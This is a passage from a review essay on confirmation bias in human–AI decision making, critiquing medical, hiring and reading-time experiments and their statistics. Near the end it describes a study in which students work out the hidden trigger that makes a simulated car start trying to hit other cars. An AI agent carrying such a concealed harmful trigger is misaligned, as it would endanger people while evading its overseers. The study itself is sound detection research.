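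A stronger test would vary how convincing the advice is. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kappes and colleagues in which people bet on their own judgments and could change the stakes after seeing a partner's opinion. Participants took account of how strongly the partner held an opinion when it agreed with theirs, but not when it contradicted theirs. Neither deference nor general stubbornness would produce this pattern. The partners were human, and the symptom checker did not express different degrees of certainty, so the symptom checker results can't show whether people treat an AI in the same way.

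Whether the symptom checker agreed with participants was randomised, but this did not make the two kinds of advice equally plausible. Suppose 80 per cent of participants choose food poisoning for a particular case. When the symptom checker agrees, it will mostly recommend food poisoning, whereas when it disagrees, it will mostly recommend a diagnosis that people had found less likely. The researchers' statistical models accounted for differences between cases, but not for which diagnosis the AI recommended. The researchers could reduce this problem by comparing participants who had already chosen the recommended diagnosis with those who received the same recommendation but had chosen a different one.

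Participants took much longer to answer after contradiction than after agreement, even allowing for a few who were distracted. Seven trials lasted more than 30 seconds, including one of 172 seconds, which raised the raw averages. A model less sensitive to such pauses estimated typical times of 2.6 seconds after agreement and 4.7 seconds after contradiction. Timing started only after the recording had finished and the answer options had reappeared, so these figures exclude any thinking participants did while listening. Contradiction also gave participants more to work out, so the extra two seconds are not good evidence of biased scrutiny.

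The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the AI's voice mattered. Each participant heard four recommendations in a human-like voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, and four in a flat, low-pitched synthetic one. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but no more competent. The choice of voice made no detectable difference to switching, confidence or time. The estimates for confidence and time were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely, but the estimate for switching was not, because so few people switched after agreement. Participants rated both voices as fairly artificial, so a real human voice might have had more influence.

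Most of the participants came from the researchers' own extended networks, and 85 per cent were under 35. They were also diagnosing invented patients. Someone worried about their own chest pain might be more reluctant to give up a reassuring explanation, or might trust what they feel over any recording.

### When the belief is about a group

People may have no opinion on a particular person's case but still hold beliefs about the group that person belongs to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) used the term "selective adherence" for the tendency to adopt algorithmic advice when it matches such a stereotype. They tested it in the Netherlands with predictions about how well a teacher would perform.

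Their first study tested for automation bias. The prediction conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and participants learned that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. The second study repeated this and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert, so it does not seem to be specific to AI.

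The third study, of civil servants, did not find selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm had led to discrimination. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert, which is plausible but is an explanation after the fact. The effect may also be weaker among officials in ordinary times, or less reliable than the second study made it seem. With one positive and one negative result, the evidence for selective adherence is weaker than the number of later papers citing it might suggest.

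These studies use a stereotype as a proxy for what each participant believes. *It's only fair when I think it's fair* (Zipperling, Deck and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how participants themselves treated men and women. Half of the 280 laypeople judged whether applicants should get credit, and half judged whether convicts would reoffend. For each of ten people, participants made a decision, saw an AI recommendation and then decided again. In the credit task, one version of the AI approved 60 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, and the other approved 40 per cent of each.

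Participants rated the AI as fairer, and their final decisions disagreed with it less often, when its approval rates for men and women were closer to those in their own first decisions. Zipperling and colleagues conclude that people override an AI whose gender bias doesn't match theirs. But they measure overriding as disagreement between the final decision and the AI, which would produce much of this result even if participants ignored the AI. Suppose two participants ignore the AI that approves three of five men and one of five women, and keep all their first answers. One who approved nobody would be counted as overriding it four times, while one who approved the same four people as the AI would be counted as never overriding it.

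The researchers also measured shared gender bias more directly, by how closely the gap between men's and women's approval rates in a participant's decisions matched the gap in the AI's. This measure did not significantly predict overriding in either task. So the study is reasonable evidence that people find an AI fairer when it decides as they do, but much weaker evidence that shared gender bias makes them accept its advice.

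### Following an AI against the stereotype

A larger experiment on hiring suggests the opposite. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports on 528 people in the United States who screened résumés for high-status jobs, such as construction manager, or low-status jobs, such as housekeeper. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and other people had rated all four résumés as similarly good. The fifth candidate was an unqualified decoy.

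Participants first made one set of choices alone and then worked with simulated AI recommendations. In the most biased versions, the AI recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. These recommendations sometimes matched and sometimes contradicted the common American stereotype that associates White people with high-status work.

People usually followed the AI, whichever candidates it favoured. From a model fitted to the choices, Wilson and colleagues estimated that, for high-status jobs, people favoured White candidates 90 per cent of the time when the AI did, and the other candidates 91 per cent of the time when the AI favoured those. For low-status jobs, people followed the AI about 86 per cent of the time when its recommendation fitted the stereotype and 85 per cent when it didn't. Without AI recommendations, they showed no significant preference between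 White and other candidates.

Milder bias had a proportionately smaller effect. Participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs 75 per cent of the time when the AI did so about 74 per cent of the time, and 25 per cent of the time when the AI did so 26 per cent of the time.

If selective adherence were strong and general, an AI that went against stereotypes should have had noticeably less influence. Wilson and colleagues also measured each participant's beliefs by asking directly about the competence of different racial groups and by using a timed sorting task meant to detect unconscious associations. On average, participants associated White people with higher status, but neither score helped predict their choices. Using individual scores is a more direct test than assuming that everyone shares the common stereotype.

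The design gave people little reason to resist, though. The candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could use the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker with no apparent downside. They also had not chosen anyone for the job before they saw the recommendation. By contrast, a police officer who thinks robbers flee by highway, or a psychologist who has just diagnosed depression, has a definite answer that an AI can contradict. The results are consistent with each other if an AI's agreement with a person's judgment about the case at hand matters more than its agreement with their general belief about a group, but no single experiment here has compared the two.

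The hiring results also cast doubt on whether people's ratings of AI advice show how much it affects their choices. Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were about 45 per cent less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI strongly favoured the other candidates. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4 per cent on average when strong AI bias fitted the stereotype, but by 49 per cent when the bias went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and the last result is the reverse of what selective adherence predicts. But people can evidently rate an AI's advice badly and still follow it, so the lower trust that the police officers reported may have had little effect on where they would go.

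### When agreement carries no information

Researchers who randomise agreement can show that it changes what people do and how sure they feel, but randomising also makes it hard to show that people are making a mistake. The symptom checker agreed on half the trials whatever the participant had chosen. It was as likely to agree with a bad diagnosis as with a good one, so neither its agreement nor its disagreement was evidence of whether the diagnosis was right.

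Suppose a participant's first diagnosis is right 60 per cent of the time. It is still right 60 per cent of the time when this symptom checker contradicts it. If the checker picks one of the other two diagnoses at random, a participant who switches to it will be right only 20 per cent of the time. By that standard, participants should not have switched, and they should not have become more confident when the checker agreed with them.

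But participants had no way of knowing this. They thought they were hearing a real symptom checker, and if they expected it to be right 70 per cent of the time, it made sense to feel surer when it agreed with them and often to switch when it didn't. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on how accurate real symptom checkers are, which the experiment did not measure. Each case had an intended answer, because the researchers built it from the symptoms listed for a single disease in an artificial dataset. However, the researchers did not score participants' answers, because they are not medical professionals and no clinician had validated the cases.

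The same difficulty affects the practical advice in the studies of professionals. Selten and colleagues and Bashkirova and Krpan both suggest that professionals who trust their own judgment could correct a faulty AI, and both worry that such people might also ignore an AI designed to correct human bias. Which happens depends on whether the professional or the AI is right. An officer who places more trust in the highway recommendation is using his knowledge of the job if cash-machine robbers do usually take the highway, but he is ignoring a useful warning if they have since moved to back roads. His trust rating would be the same in either case.

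## Repeated expert judgments checked against a right answer

Medical researchers can often tell whether the clinician or the AI was right by using cases with a known answer, such as tissue images in which someone has already marked every cell. If clinicians judge the same cases alone and with an AI system, researchers can count how often they kept a mistake because the AI made the same one, and how often they corrected a mistake because the AI contradicted them.

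### False confirmation

In a 2024 study, Rikard Rosenbacke counted false confirmations among physicians who judged the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. A false confirmation is a wrong answer that a person keeps after an AI makes the same mistake. According to Rosbach and colleagues, almost none of the physicians changed a wrong answer that the AI agreed with, and false confirmations made up two thirds of all errors in the study.

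The two-thirds figure is a poor measure of bias, because the better physicians handle disagreement with the AI, the larger the share of their remaining errors that are false confirmations. Suppose a physician answers 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both will be wrong in about six. A physician who ignores the AI makes 30 errors, so false confirmations are 20 per cent of the total. One who always copies the AI makes 20 errors, and the share is 30 per cent. One who settles every disagreement correctly makes only the six shared errors, and the share is 100 per cent.

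A share of two thirds could therefore mean that Rosenbacke's physicians handled disagreements well, or that they and the AI tended to misjudge the same patients. The physicians also had some reason to keep their answers after the AI agreed. The AI's agreement did harm only where a physician would otherwise have caught the mistake. To estimate how often that happens, researchers need physicians to reconsider the same cases without AI.

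### Measuring how far an estimate moves

For numerical answers, the usual measure of the AI's influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who starts at 40, sees an AI estimate of 60 and ends at 45 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight on the advice is 0.25. If the adviser is as accurate as the person and makes independent errors, the best policy is to average the two estimates, which gives a weight of 0.5. People usually move only about 30 per cent of the way.

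The weight of advice can fall below 0, if people move away from the advice, or rise above 1, if they overshoot it. Rosbach and colleagues used a related measure that always stays between 0 and 1, here called the adjustment score:

adjustment score = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. The two measures are equal when the final estimate lies between the initial one and the advice. But if the person who started at 40 moves away from the AI's 60, to 35, the weight of advice is −0.25, while the adjustment score is 0.17, the same as for a small move toward the advice.

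Because the adjustment score ignores direction, chance variation in people's estimates can look like a response to advice. Suppose a pathologist ignores the AI and estimates 40 the first time she sees an image and 44 the second time. If the AI's estimate was 45, her adjustment score is 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.80. If it was 70, her score is 4 / (26 + 4) = 0.13. She seems to have accepted advice close to her own view and dismissed advice far from it, although she used neither.

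If she had drifted down to 36 instead, her scores would have been 0.31 and 0.11. Her average score across both directions is about 0.55 for close advice and 0.12 for distant advice. Her weight of advice would average zero in both cases, because the upward and downward movements cancel out. Noise alone can therefore make the adjustment score look like evidence of confirmation bias.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

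Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Pathologists normally estimate it by eye and often disagree. The images came from public collections in which experts had checked the labels on individual cells, so the researchers knew the right percentages.

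The participants first judged all 20 images without AI. Two weeks later they judged them again with the estimate of a working AI model, which also showed examples of the cells it had detected. The model detected cells very accurately in about half the images and made substantial errors in the others. In each round, participants judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. They could still answer after it ran out, but by then the image had blurred.

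The researchers first kept only assisted estimates that were more than five percentage points from the truth, and only where the unaided estimate, the AI's estimate and the assisted estimate all erred in the same direction. This left 216 of 560 estimates. Among these, the closer the AI's estimate was to a pathologist's unaided estimate, the closer the pathologist's assisted estimate was to the AI's. Each extra point between the unaided estimate and the AI's went with an extra 0.61 points between the assisted estimate and the AI's.

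But this is also true of people with no preference for agreeing advice. Someone who always moves 39 per cent of the way to the AI's estimate leaves 61 per cent of the gap, and so has a slope of 0.61. Someone who ignores the AI has a slope of 1, which is the strongest bias by this measure. The relationship also appeared when the assisted estimates were within five points of the truth, with a slope of 0.52.

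Rosbach and colleagues recognised that stubbornness or a fixed weight on the AI could explain the first result, so they also analysed the cases in which both the unaided and the assisted estimates were more than five points off. They split these cases by whether the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the unaided one, then estimated how much weight the pathologists' final answers in each group placed on their own first estimate and on the AI's.

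| | AI within 15 points of the unaided estimate | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the unaided estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average adjustment score | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence with AI (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

A fixed weight would have produced similar figures in both columns, so Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the pathologists favoured agreeing advice. However, the gap between the two AI weights is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.18 if the two groups are treated as independent, so it could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers did not test the gap directly. The 0.60 is itself imprecise, with a standard error of 0.17, because when two estimates are close together it is hard to tell which one a person followed.

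The researchers also filtered the two groups differently. In the close group, they again required the unaided estimate, the AI's estimate and the assisted estimate to err in the same direction, and the AI's estimate to be more than five points off. They imposed neither condition on the distant group. The filter therefore excluded pathologists who ended up on the opposite side of the truth from the AI, but only from the close group. This removes some of the clearest cases of people not following the AI from the group in which the hypothesis predicts that they will follow it.

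Neither step deals with noise. Chance variation could produce a gap about as large as the one between the adjustment scores, 0.55 against 0.49. Suppose a pathologist starts at 40, always moves 45 per cent of the way to the AI's estimate, and then drifts up or down by four points at random. Her adjustment score will average 0.52 when the AI's estimate is 45 and 0.45 when it is 70. That gap is slightly larger than the real pathologists' gap, even though she gives both kinds of advice the same weight.

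Noise affects the regression weights differently. If a pathologist misjudges an image unusually badly the first time, her second estimate will probably be more typical of her. A reasonably accurate AI's estimate will often be closer to that typical estimate than to her first one, so she will seem to have moved towards the AI even if she ignored it. It is hard to know how much this affected each group, because no one judged the images twice without AI. A control group that did so would have helped more than any further filtering of the data.

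The difference in confidence is harder to attribute to noise, and it fits the idea that agreement reassures people. But the researchers compared only confidence ratings from the AI-assisted round. The pathologists may already have felt surer about the images in the close group when they judged them alone.

### The effect of time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, since people in a hurry may fall back on what they already believe. Instead, the slope from the first step fell from 0.65 to 0.56. Reliance on the AI increased, and the average adjustment score rose from 0.49 to 0.55. The researchers suggest that automation bias partly displaced confirmation bias.

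These may be the same finding measured twice. If people moved 35 per cent of the way to the AI's answer, the slope would be 0.65, and if they moved 44 per cent, it would be 0.56. Anyone who follows the AI more closely will have a smaller slope, whether or not they care if it agrees with them. The countdown may therefore have made the pathologists rely on the AI more without changing how they responded to its agreement with them.

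*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that appears to use the same experiment, presents the results as evidence of automation bias and anchoring. Over all 560 assisted estimates, the weight was 0.44 on the AI and 0.55 on the unaided estimate. The weight on the AI rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. Participants with more experience relied on the AI less.

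The later paper also reports harmful changes. Some DNA tests need at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of that threshold as the true value. Pathologists switched from the right side to the wrong side in agreement with the AI in 38 cases, and from the wrong side to the right side in agreement with it in 29. The average error still fell from about 14 percentage points to 12, so the AI made estimates more accurate but slightly worsened the decisions that depended on the threshold. Some of these switches would probably have happened without the AI, since a pathologist who estimates 24 per cent may estimate 26 two weeks later.

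Neither paper reports false confirmation as a share of errors, but it can be roughly calculated from the published figures. The 216 estimates from the first step are 60 per cent of the 357 assisted estimates that were more than five points off. This is close to Rosenbacke's two thirds, although the definition is looser, since the unaided estimate or the AI's might have been off by only a point or two. Some images may also mislead both people and software.

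### Ear specialists who usually accepted the AI

The clearest evidence against strong confirmation bias among experts comes from a hospital in Seoul. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked three professors of ear medicine, five senior residents and five junior residents to diagnose 100 images of eardrums. The main question was whether each image showed a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Two specialists had independently reached the same answer for every image. Three months later, the same clinicians diagnosed the images again, in a new order and with the AI's diagnosis shown beside each one.

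This gave 1,300 pairs of diagnoses. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of them, and they accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, or 79.2 per cent. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 64 to 90 per cent, still below the AI's 95 per cent.

Clinicians were also selective, accepting about 85 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them but only about 30 per cent of the incorrect advice. These percentages are calculated from the published counts and the AI's 95 per cent accuracy, which means that it was wrong about five images.

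False confirmation was rare. Clinicians gave a wrong final diagnosis 129 times. In 87 of these cases, their first diagnosis had differed from the AI's. In another 33, their first diagnosis had been correct and had matched the AI's, but they then changed it to a wrong one. In the remaining nine cases, or 7 per cent, the clinician and the AI might have shared a mistake from the start. The share in Rosenbacke's study was two thirds, but these clinicians were not necessarily less biased. The AI was wrong about only five images, so there were few opportunities for false confirmation.

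In the 33 cases, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI supported, which neither confirmation bias nor automation bias can explain. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation between readings, which the pathology study could not measure. The changes affected about 4 per cent of correct first diagnoses that matched the AI's. Clinicians might well have changed more of their correct diagnoses if the AI had not agreed with them.

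An acceptance rate of 79 per cent suggests that experts don't routinely dismiss advice that contradicts them, but they may still have a milder bias. When the AI and a clinician disagreed, the AI was right about 89 per cent of the time and the clinician's final answer was right 83 per cent of the time, so the clinicians would have done better by always accepting the AI's advice. The professors accepted it in only 66 per cent of disagreements, and when they rejected it they were right 42 per cent of the time. This shows that they gave the AI too little weight, as the radiologists did, but it doesn't show that they discounted its advice because it contradicted them.

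The three-month gap limits what the study can show about confirmation bias in either direction. The clinicians probably remembered few of their first diagnoses, and the gap would have weakened any commitment to them. They also saw the AI's answer together with the image. A clinician who "accepted" advice that contradicted their first diagnosis may therefore have had no contrary opinion at the time. The clinicians always worked without AI first, so some of their improvement may have come from three more months of training.

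### Measuring influence rather than agreement

Clinicians who have just given an answer seem to resist advice more. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), reanalysed four medical experiments that used the two-step design. They report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the four samples they describe total 314 people. The clinicians' final answers matched the AI's 71 to 81 per cent of the time, but in many of those cases they had already given the same answer before seeing any advice.

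To separate influence from agreement, the researchers sorted decisions into eight patterns, based on whether the initial judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, false confirmation is the pattern in which all three are wrong. Campagner and colleagues associate it with automation complacency rather than confirmation bias, which illustrates how hard it is to infer the cause from the pattern alone.

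Three of their measures are most useful here:

- The influence index is the clinician's agreement with the AI after seeing the advice, minus their agreement before seeing it, with both corrected for chance.
- The self-anchoring measure compares how often clinicians who were wrong rejected correct advice with how often they accepted it. It is a ratio of odds, and a value above 1 means that rejection was more common.
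- The automation-bias measure does the same for clinicians who were right and received wrong advice. A value above 1 means that they gave in more often than they held firm.

| Task | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Self-anchoring | Automation bias | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 6.94 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bowel disease in endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 1.90 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
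| Heart traces (ECGs) | 21 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The same formulas would give the clinicians in Seoul a self-anchoring score of about 0.13 and an automation-bias score of about 0.4. Only the orthopaedists reading X-rays were nearly as open to correct advice, and there were only seven of them, with 12 images each.

The radiologists reading knee scans switched to the AI's answer in only about one in ten disagreements, a rate estimated from the rounded figures. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists overlooked correct advice too often and suggest teaching them more about what the technology can do.

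However, these radiologists were right 79 per cent of the time on their own, and the AI was right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would have been right in about 52 per cent of disagreements, so a radiologist with no other clue about which of them was right would have gained almost nothing by switching. By keeping their first answers, the radiologists missed some corrections but also avoided nearly all the wrong advice, as the automation-bias score of 0.02 shows. In Seoul, the AI was far more accurate than the clinicians, and accepting its advice was usually the right choice, so some of the difference in acceptance between the two studies may be sensible.

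In the MRI figures, the overall influence index is zero, but every reported subgroup has a positive index, between 0.03 and 0.18. The overall figure therefore probably understates the AI's influence.

None of these measures isolates confirmation bias. A high self-anchoring score shows that people kept their wrong answers. To show that they favoured advice that agreed with them, researchers would also need to know how they responded to such advice. Campagner and colleagues partly address this by including changes in confidence in another measure, appropriate reliance. They count reliance as appropriate if a clinician becomes more confident when she and the AI are both right, and less confident when both are wrong.

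This is a reasonable way to score outcomes, but a strange standard for judging clinicians. A clinician who sees the AI agree with her usually can't tell whether they are both right or both wrong. If she trusts the AI at all, she should become more confident either way. By this measure, a perfectly rational clinician would fail whenever she and the AI made the same mistake.

### What clinicians and reviewers report

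Few medical studies measure enough to detect confirmation bias. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals working with AI. Only seven measured whether people changed their decisions after seeing the advice, and two of those used the weight-of-advice measure. Eight measured how often clinicians and the AI agreed.

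The review covers expertise, explanations, the AI's correctness and clinicians' attitudes to AI, among other influences, but it does not treat confirmation bias as a separate factor. This omission reflects what researchers have studied more than how common the bias is. Jackson and colleagues also excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, which would rule out the studies of pathologists and ear specialists.

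Several of their findings bear indirectly on confirmation bias. In two studies, clinicians who were less confident in their first decision were more likely to switch to the AI's. This fits both Bayes' theorem and most accounts of confirmation bias. Experts agreed with AI recommendations less often than non-experts did in five studies, but another five found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement. In two studies, experts were also less likely to follow incorrect advice, so their resistance was sometimes useful. Jackson and colleagues cite two trials of AI tools in actual hospital care in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgment, and patients fared no better as a result.

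In interviews, clinicians have given some reasons for rejecting such advice. Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 21 qualitative studies of AI tools that work from patient records. Clinicians often complained that the tools lacked information they themselves relied on, such as free-text notes, bedside observations and what patients told them. One intensive-care doctor dismissed a recommended dose of fluids as too small, "like sprinkling water on her".

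Clinicians who have information the AI lacks have good reason to discount its output when it contradicts them. In most of the experiments in this section, though, the clinician and the AI had only the same image, so this reason did not apply. Clinicians may still have discounted the AI out of a habit formed on the ward. Parsons and colleagues' interviews can't show whether the information the AI lacked would have changed the decision, or whether the same clinicians would have complained that it was missing if the AI had agreed with them.

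## Response time, watching time and other traces of attention

Clinicians interviewed about why they rejected an AI's advice may not know the real reason. Some researchers therefore record how long people spend on an output, which parts they look at and whether they go back to the evidence behind it. These records are most useful for testing whether people check an AI's answer less when it matches their own.

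### What the logs record

| Trace | How researchers log it | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | A clock runs from the appearance of the AI output to the final answer | Difficulty of the case, length of the output, interruptions |
| Time on screen (dwell time) | Software notes when a page opens and when the participant moves on | Length and wording of the text, looking away |
| Watching time | The video player notes which stretches of a recording have run | Length of the recording, leaving it running unwatched |
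| Replays and skips | The player notes each jump backwards or forwards | Confusing footage, boredom |
| Clicks | The page notes each item a participant opens | Position on the page, an inviting title |
| Eye movements | A camera estimates many times a second where on the screen the eyes are pointing | Amount of material in each area, hard words, staring without reading |

A single measure of response time often covers several activities. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024), decision time includes reviewing the patient's data, considering the AI's recommendation, deciding and entering the answer. A slow response could mean that someone studied the AI's advice closely or reread the data. Deadlines also matter, since the pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues relied on the AI more when they had a ten-second countdown.

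Edwards and Smith came closer to measuring reading time alone. They showed each argument's premise on one screen and its conclusion on the next, let participants move on at their own pace, and stopped timing before participants gave a rating. On average, participants took about as long to read arguments for a position as arguments against it (12.4 and 11.8 seconds).

Watching time is a looser measure of attention. *WatchLens* (2026), which describes a platform for experiments on video recommendations, defines watch duration as the time spent on a single watch page, so it includes time when the page is open but the viewer is not watching.

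Eye tracking avoids this problem, but people look longer at an area just because it contains more. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compares two versions of a tool that gives advice on shift plans. Participants spent a median of 18.8 per cent of their viewing time on the area with the advice when it had no explanations and 23.7 per cent when it did. With explanations, they also looked less at the shift plan itself. The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need to verify the advice against the plan, but the eye movements would look the same if participants had verified less than they should.

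### Two opposite predictions

Confirmation bias could increase or decrease the time people spend on material that agrees with their views. They may spend more time on it because they prefer supporting material, a tendency called selective exposure, or less because they scrutinize it less, accepting it after a glance while searching unwelcome material for flaws.

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez ran the classic experiment on reduced scrutiny in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reproduces a summary by the psychologist Dan Gilbert. Participants thought they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip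 was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants for whom this was bad news waited much longer before accepting the result.

Everyone looked at the same strip, so its length or difficulty can't explain the difference, but expectations might. Suppose a participant thinks she is 90 per cent likely to be healthy, and that half of the strips that are going to turn green do so within 20 seconds. If green means healthy, then after 20 seconds without a change she should think it 82 per cent likely that the strip will turn green, so it makes sense to keep waiting. If green means deficient, the chance is only about 5 per cent. Even if she had no preference for either result, she would wait longer when green means healthy, because she expects to be healthy.

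In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence from unflattering facts on cards and could stop whenever they had reached a firm conclusion. People who disliked the student stopped early, while people who liked the student kept turning over cards. Both experiments varied what people wanted to be true. In AI-advice experiments, participants have usually just answered a question in which they have little at stake, so the effect may be weaker.

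Edwards and Smith tested beliefs instead, by having 54 students read an argument for each side of seven issues, including the death penalty and hitting children. The students disagreed on these issues, so the same argument fit some students' beliefs and contradicted others'. Students spent longer on the argument that contradicted their beliefs on all seven issues, and the difference was statistically significant on five. They later listed their thoughts about some of the arguments' conclusions. On the same five issues, students who rejected a conclusion wrote more refutations of it than those who accepted it. This suggests that students spent the extra reading time finding objections, although they listed their thoughts in a separate task.

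Boonprakong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias-Aware Systems*, review other reading experiments with mixed results. In some, people spent longer on material they agreed with, in others they spent longer on material that challenged their views, and in some there was no clear difference. The review suggests that an experiment's design may matter. Someone browsing the news can skip an article they expect to dislike, but someone who has to read one statement at a time can't, and may slow down over one they disagree with. So the same person could open mostly articles they agree with, yet read the few others slowly. In one eye-tracking experiment in the review, people looked for about equally long at social media posts they agreed and disagreed with, but were more likely to select the ones they agreed with.

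Most AI-advice experiments show participants one output and require an answer, so reduced scrutiny is the more relevant prediction. Researchers need to choose their prediction in advance, because if both longer and shorter viewing times can count as evidence of confirmation bias, almost any result will seem to support it.

### Half as long when the AI agrees

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare ways of explaining an AI's suggestions. They were surprised that participants often spent very little time on the explanations, so they examined what affected that time.

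Their analysis covers 283 people in a two-step design. In 15 cases, each person predicted whether a Portuguese university student would graduate or drop out, based on a table of grades, family background, tuition payments and other facts. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. About a quarter of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw the most influential facts highlighted in the table, plotted in a bar chart or described in several paragraphs.

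Participants took 54 per cent as long over the second decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it contradicted it. Contradiction therefore made the second decision about 1.8 times as long, almost exactly the ratio in the symptom-checker experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues. The type of explanation had a larger effect. Compared with no explanation, highlighting multiplied the time by 1.9, a bar chart by 3.2 and text by 4.0.

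Spending less time checking an AI answer that agrees with one's own can be a sensible way to save effort. Participants' first answers were right 65.5 per cent of the time and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right 84 per cent of the time, so even a perfect check would correct only 16 per cent of those answers. When they disagreed, the AI would be right 59 per cent of the time, so a perfect check would correct 41 per cent of the answers of someone who simply followed the AI. Participants who checked less after agreement would miss more false confirmations, but those with limited time might reasonably accept that.

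An attention check used by Spillner and colleagues doesn't show whether people read explanations less carefully when the AI agrees with them. In the second round of data collection, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer, against the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent failed this one. But the instruction appeared only in the easiest case, where every participant's first answer was correct and matched the AI's. The failure rate might have been just as high for an explanation that contradicted them. Some participants may also have read the instruction and ignored it, since following it meant giving an answer they thought was wrong.

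Participants changed their answer in 42.9 per cent of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 0.7 per cent when it agreed. When it contradicted them, they switched more often if the AI was right (48 per cent) than if it was wrong (34 per cent), so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent.

Spillner and colleagues also report that each doubling of the first decision time went with a 26 per cent longer second decision. That figure is correct only if they used base-2 logarithms for the first decision time, and they don't state the base. Their results show that they used natural logarithms for the second decision time. If they did the same for the first, the second decision was 26 per cent longer when the first decision time was multiplied by about 2.7, and only about 18 per cent longer when it was doubled.

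With the same correction, doubling the first decision time would lower the odds of switching by about 13 per cent instead of 18, and doubling the second would raise them by about 9 per cent instead of 13. The increase is not statistically significant with or without the correction.

Participants who took longer over their first answer were less willing to switch. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who think longer about an answer become attached to it. Elsewhere they suggest that a slow first decision may indicate doubt, but doubt should make people more willing to switch. For the second decision, the estimate is slightly in the direction of more switching among participants who took longer. This does not fit well with the idea that people use the extra time to find fault with unwelcome advice, which should have led them to switch less often.

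Spending longer also did not reliably mean checking better. Text explanations took the most time, but participants with no previous experience of AI followed contradicting advice with a text explanation almost as often when it was wrong (73 per cent) as when it was right (77 per cent). Across all explanation types, participants who took under two seconds over the second decision were right 75 per cent of the time, and those who took over 20 seconds were right 67 per cent of the time. The quick decisions probably included more of the easy cases on which the participant and the AI agreed.

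### Watching recordings

Watching time could be a useful measure when the AI output is a recording of what a system did. Someone with a theory about why a self-driving car swerved might stop watching after seeing a few clips that fit the theory.

In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) asked 13 graduate students to work out what made a simulated car start trying to hit other cars. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane, above another car on the screen. Students watched two clips, proposed what the trigger might be and then tested their ideas on more clips. Eight of them could request clips with particular features, such as the lane in which the car started. The other five went through clips that an algorithm had selected.

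The students had already formed a hypothesis before the final round of watching, so the experiment is relevant to prior belief. Six of the eight who could request clips revised their hypotheses, and four of those six improved their answers. Amitai and colleagues attribute a needless rise in confidence to confirmation bias, apparently in one student and at most in two. They based this on confidence ratings and session recordings, not on watching time, and they warn that the sample is small.

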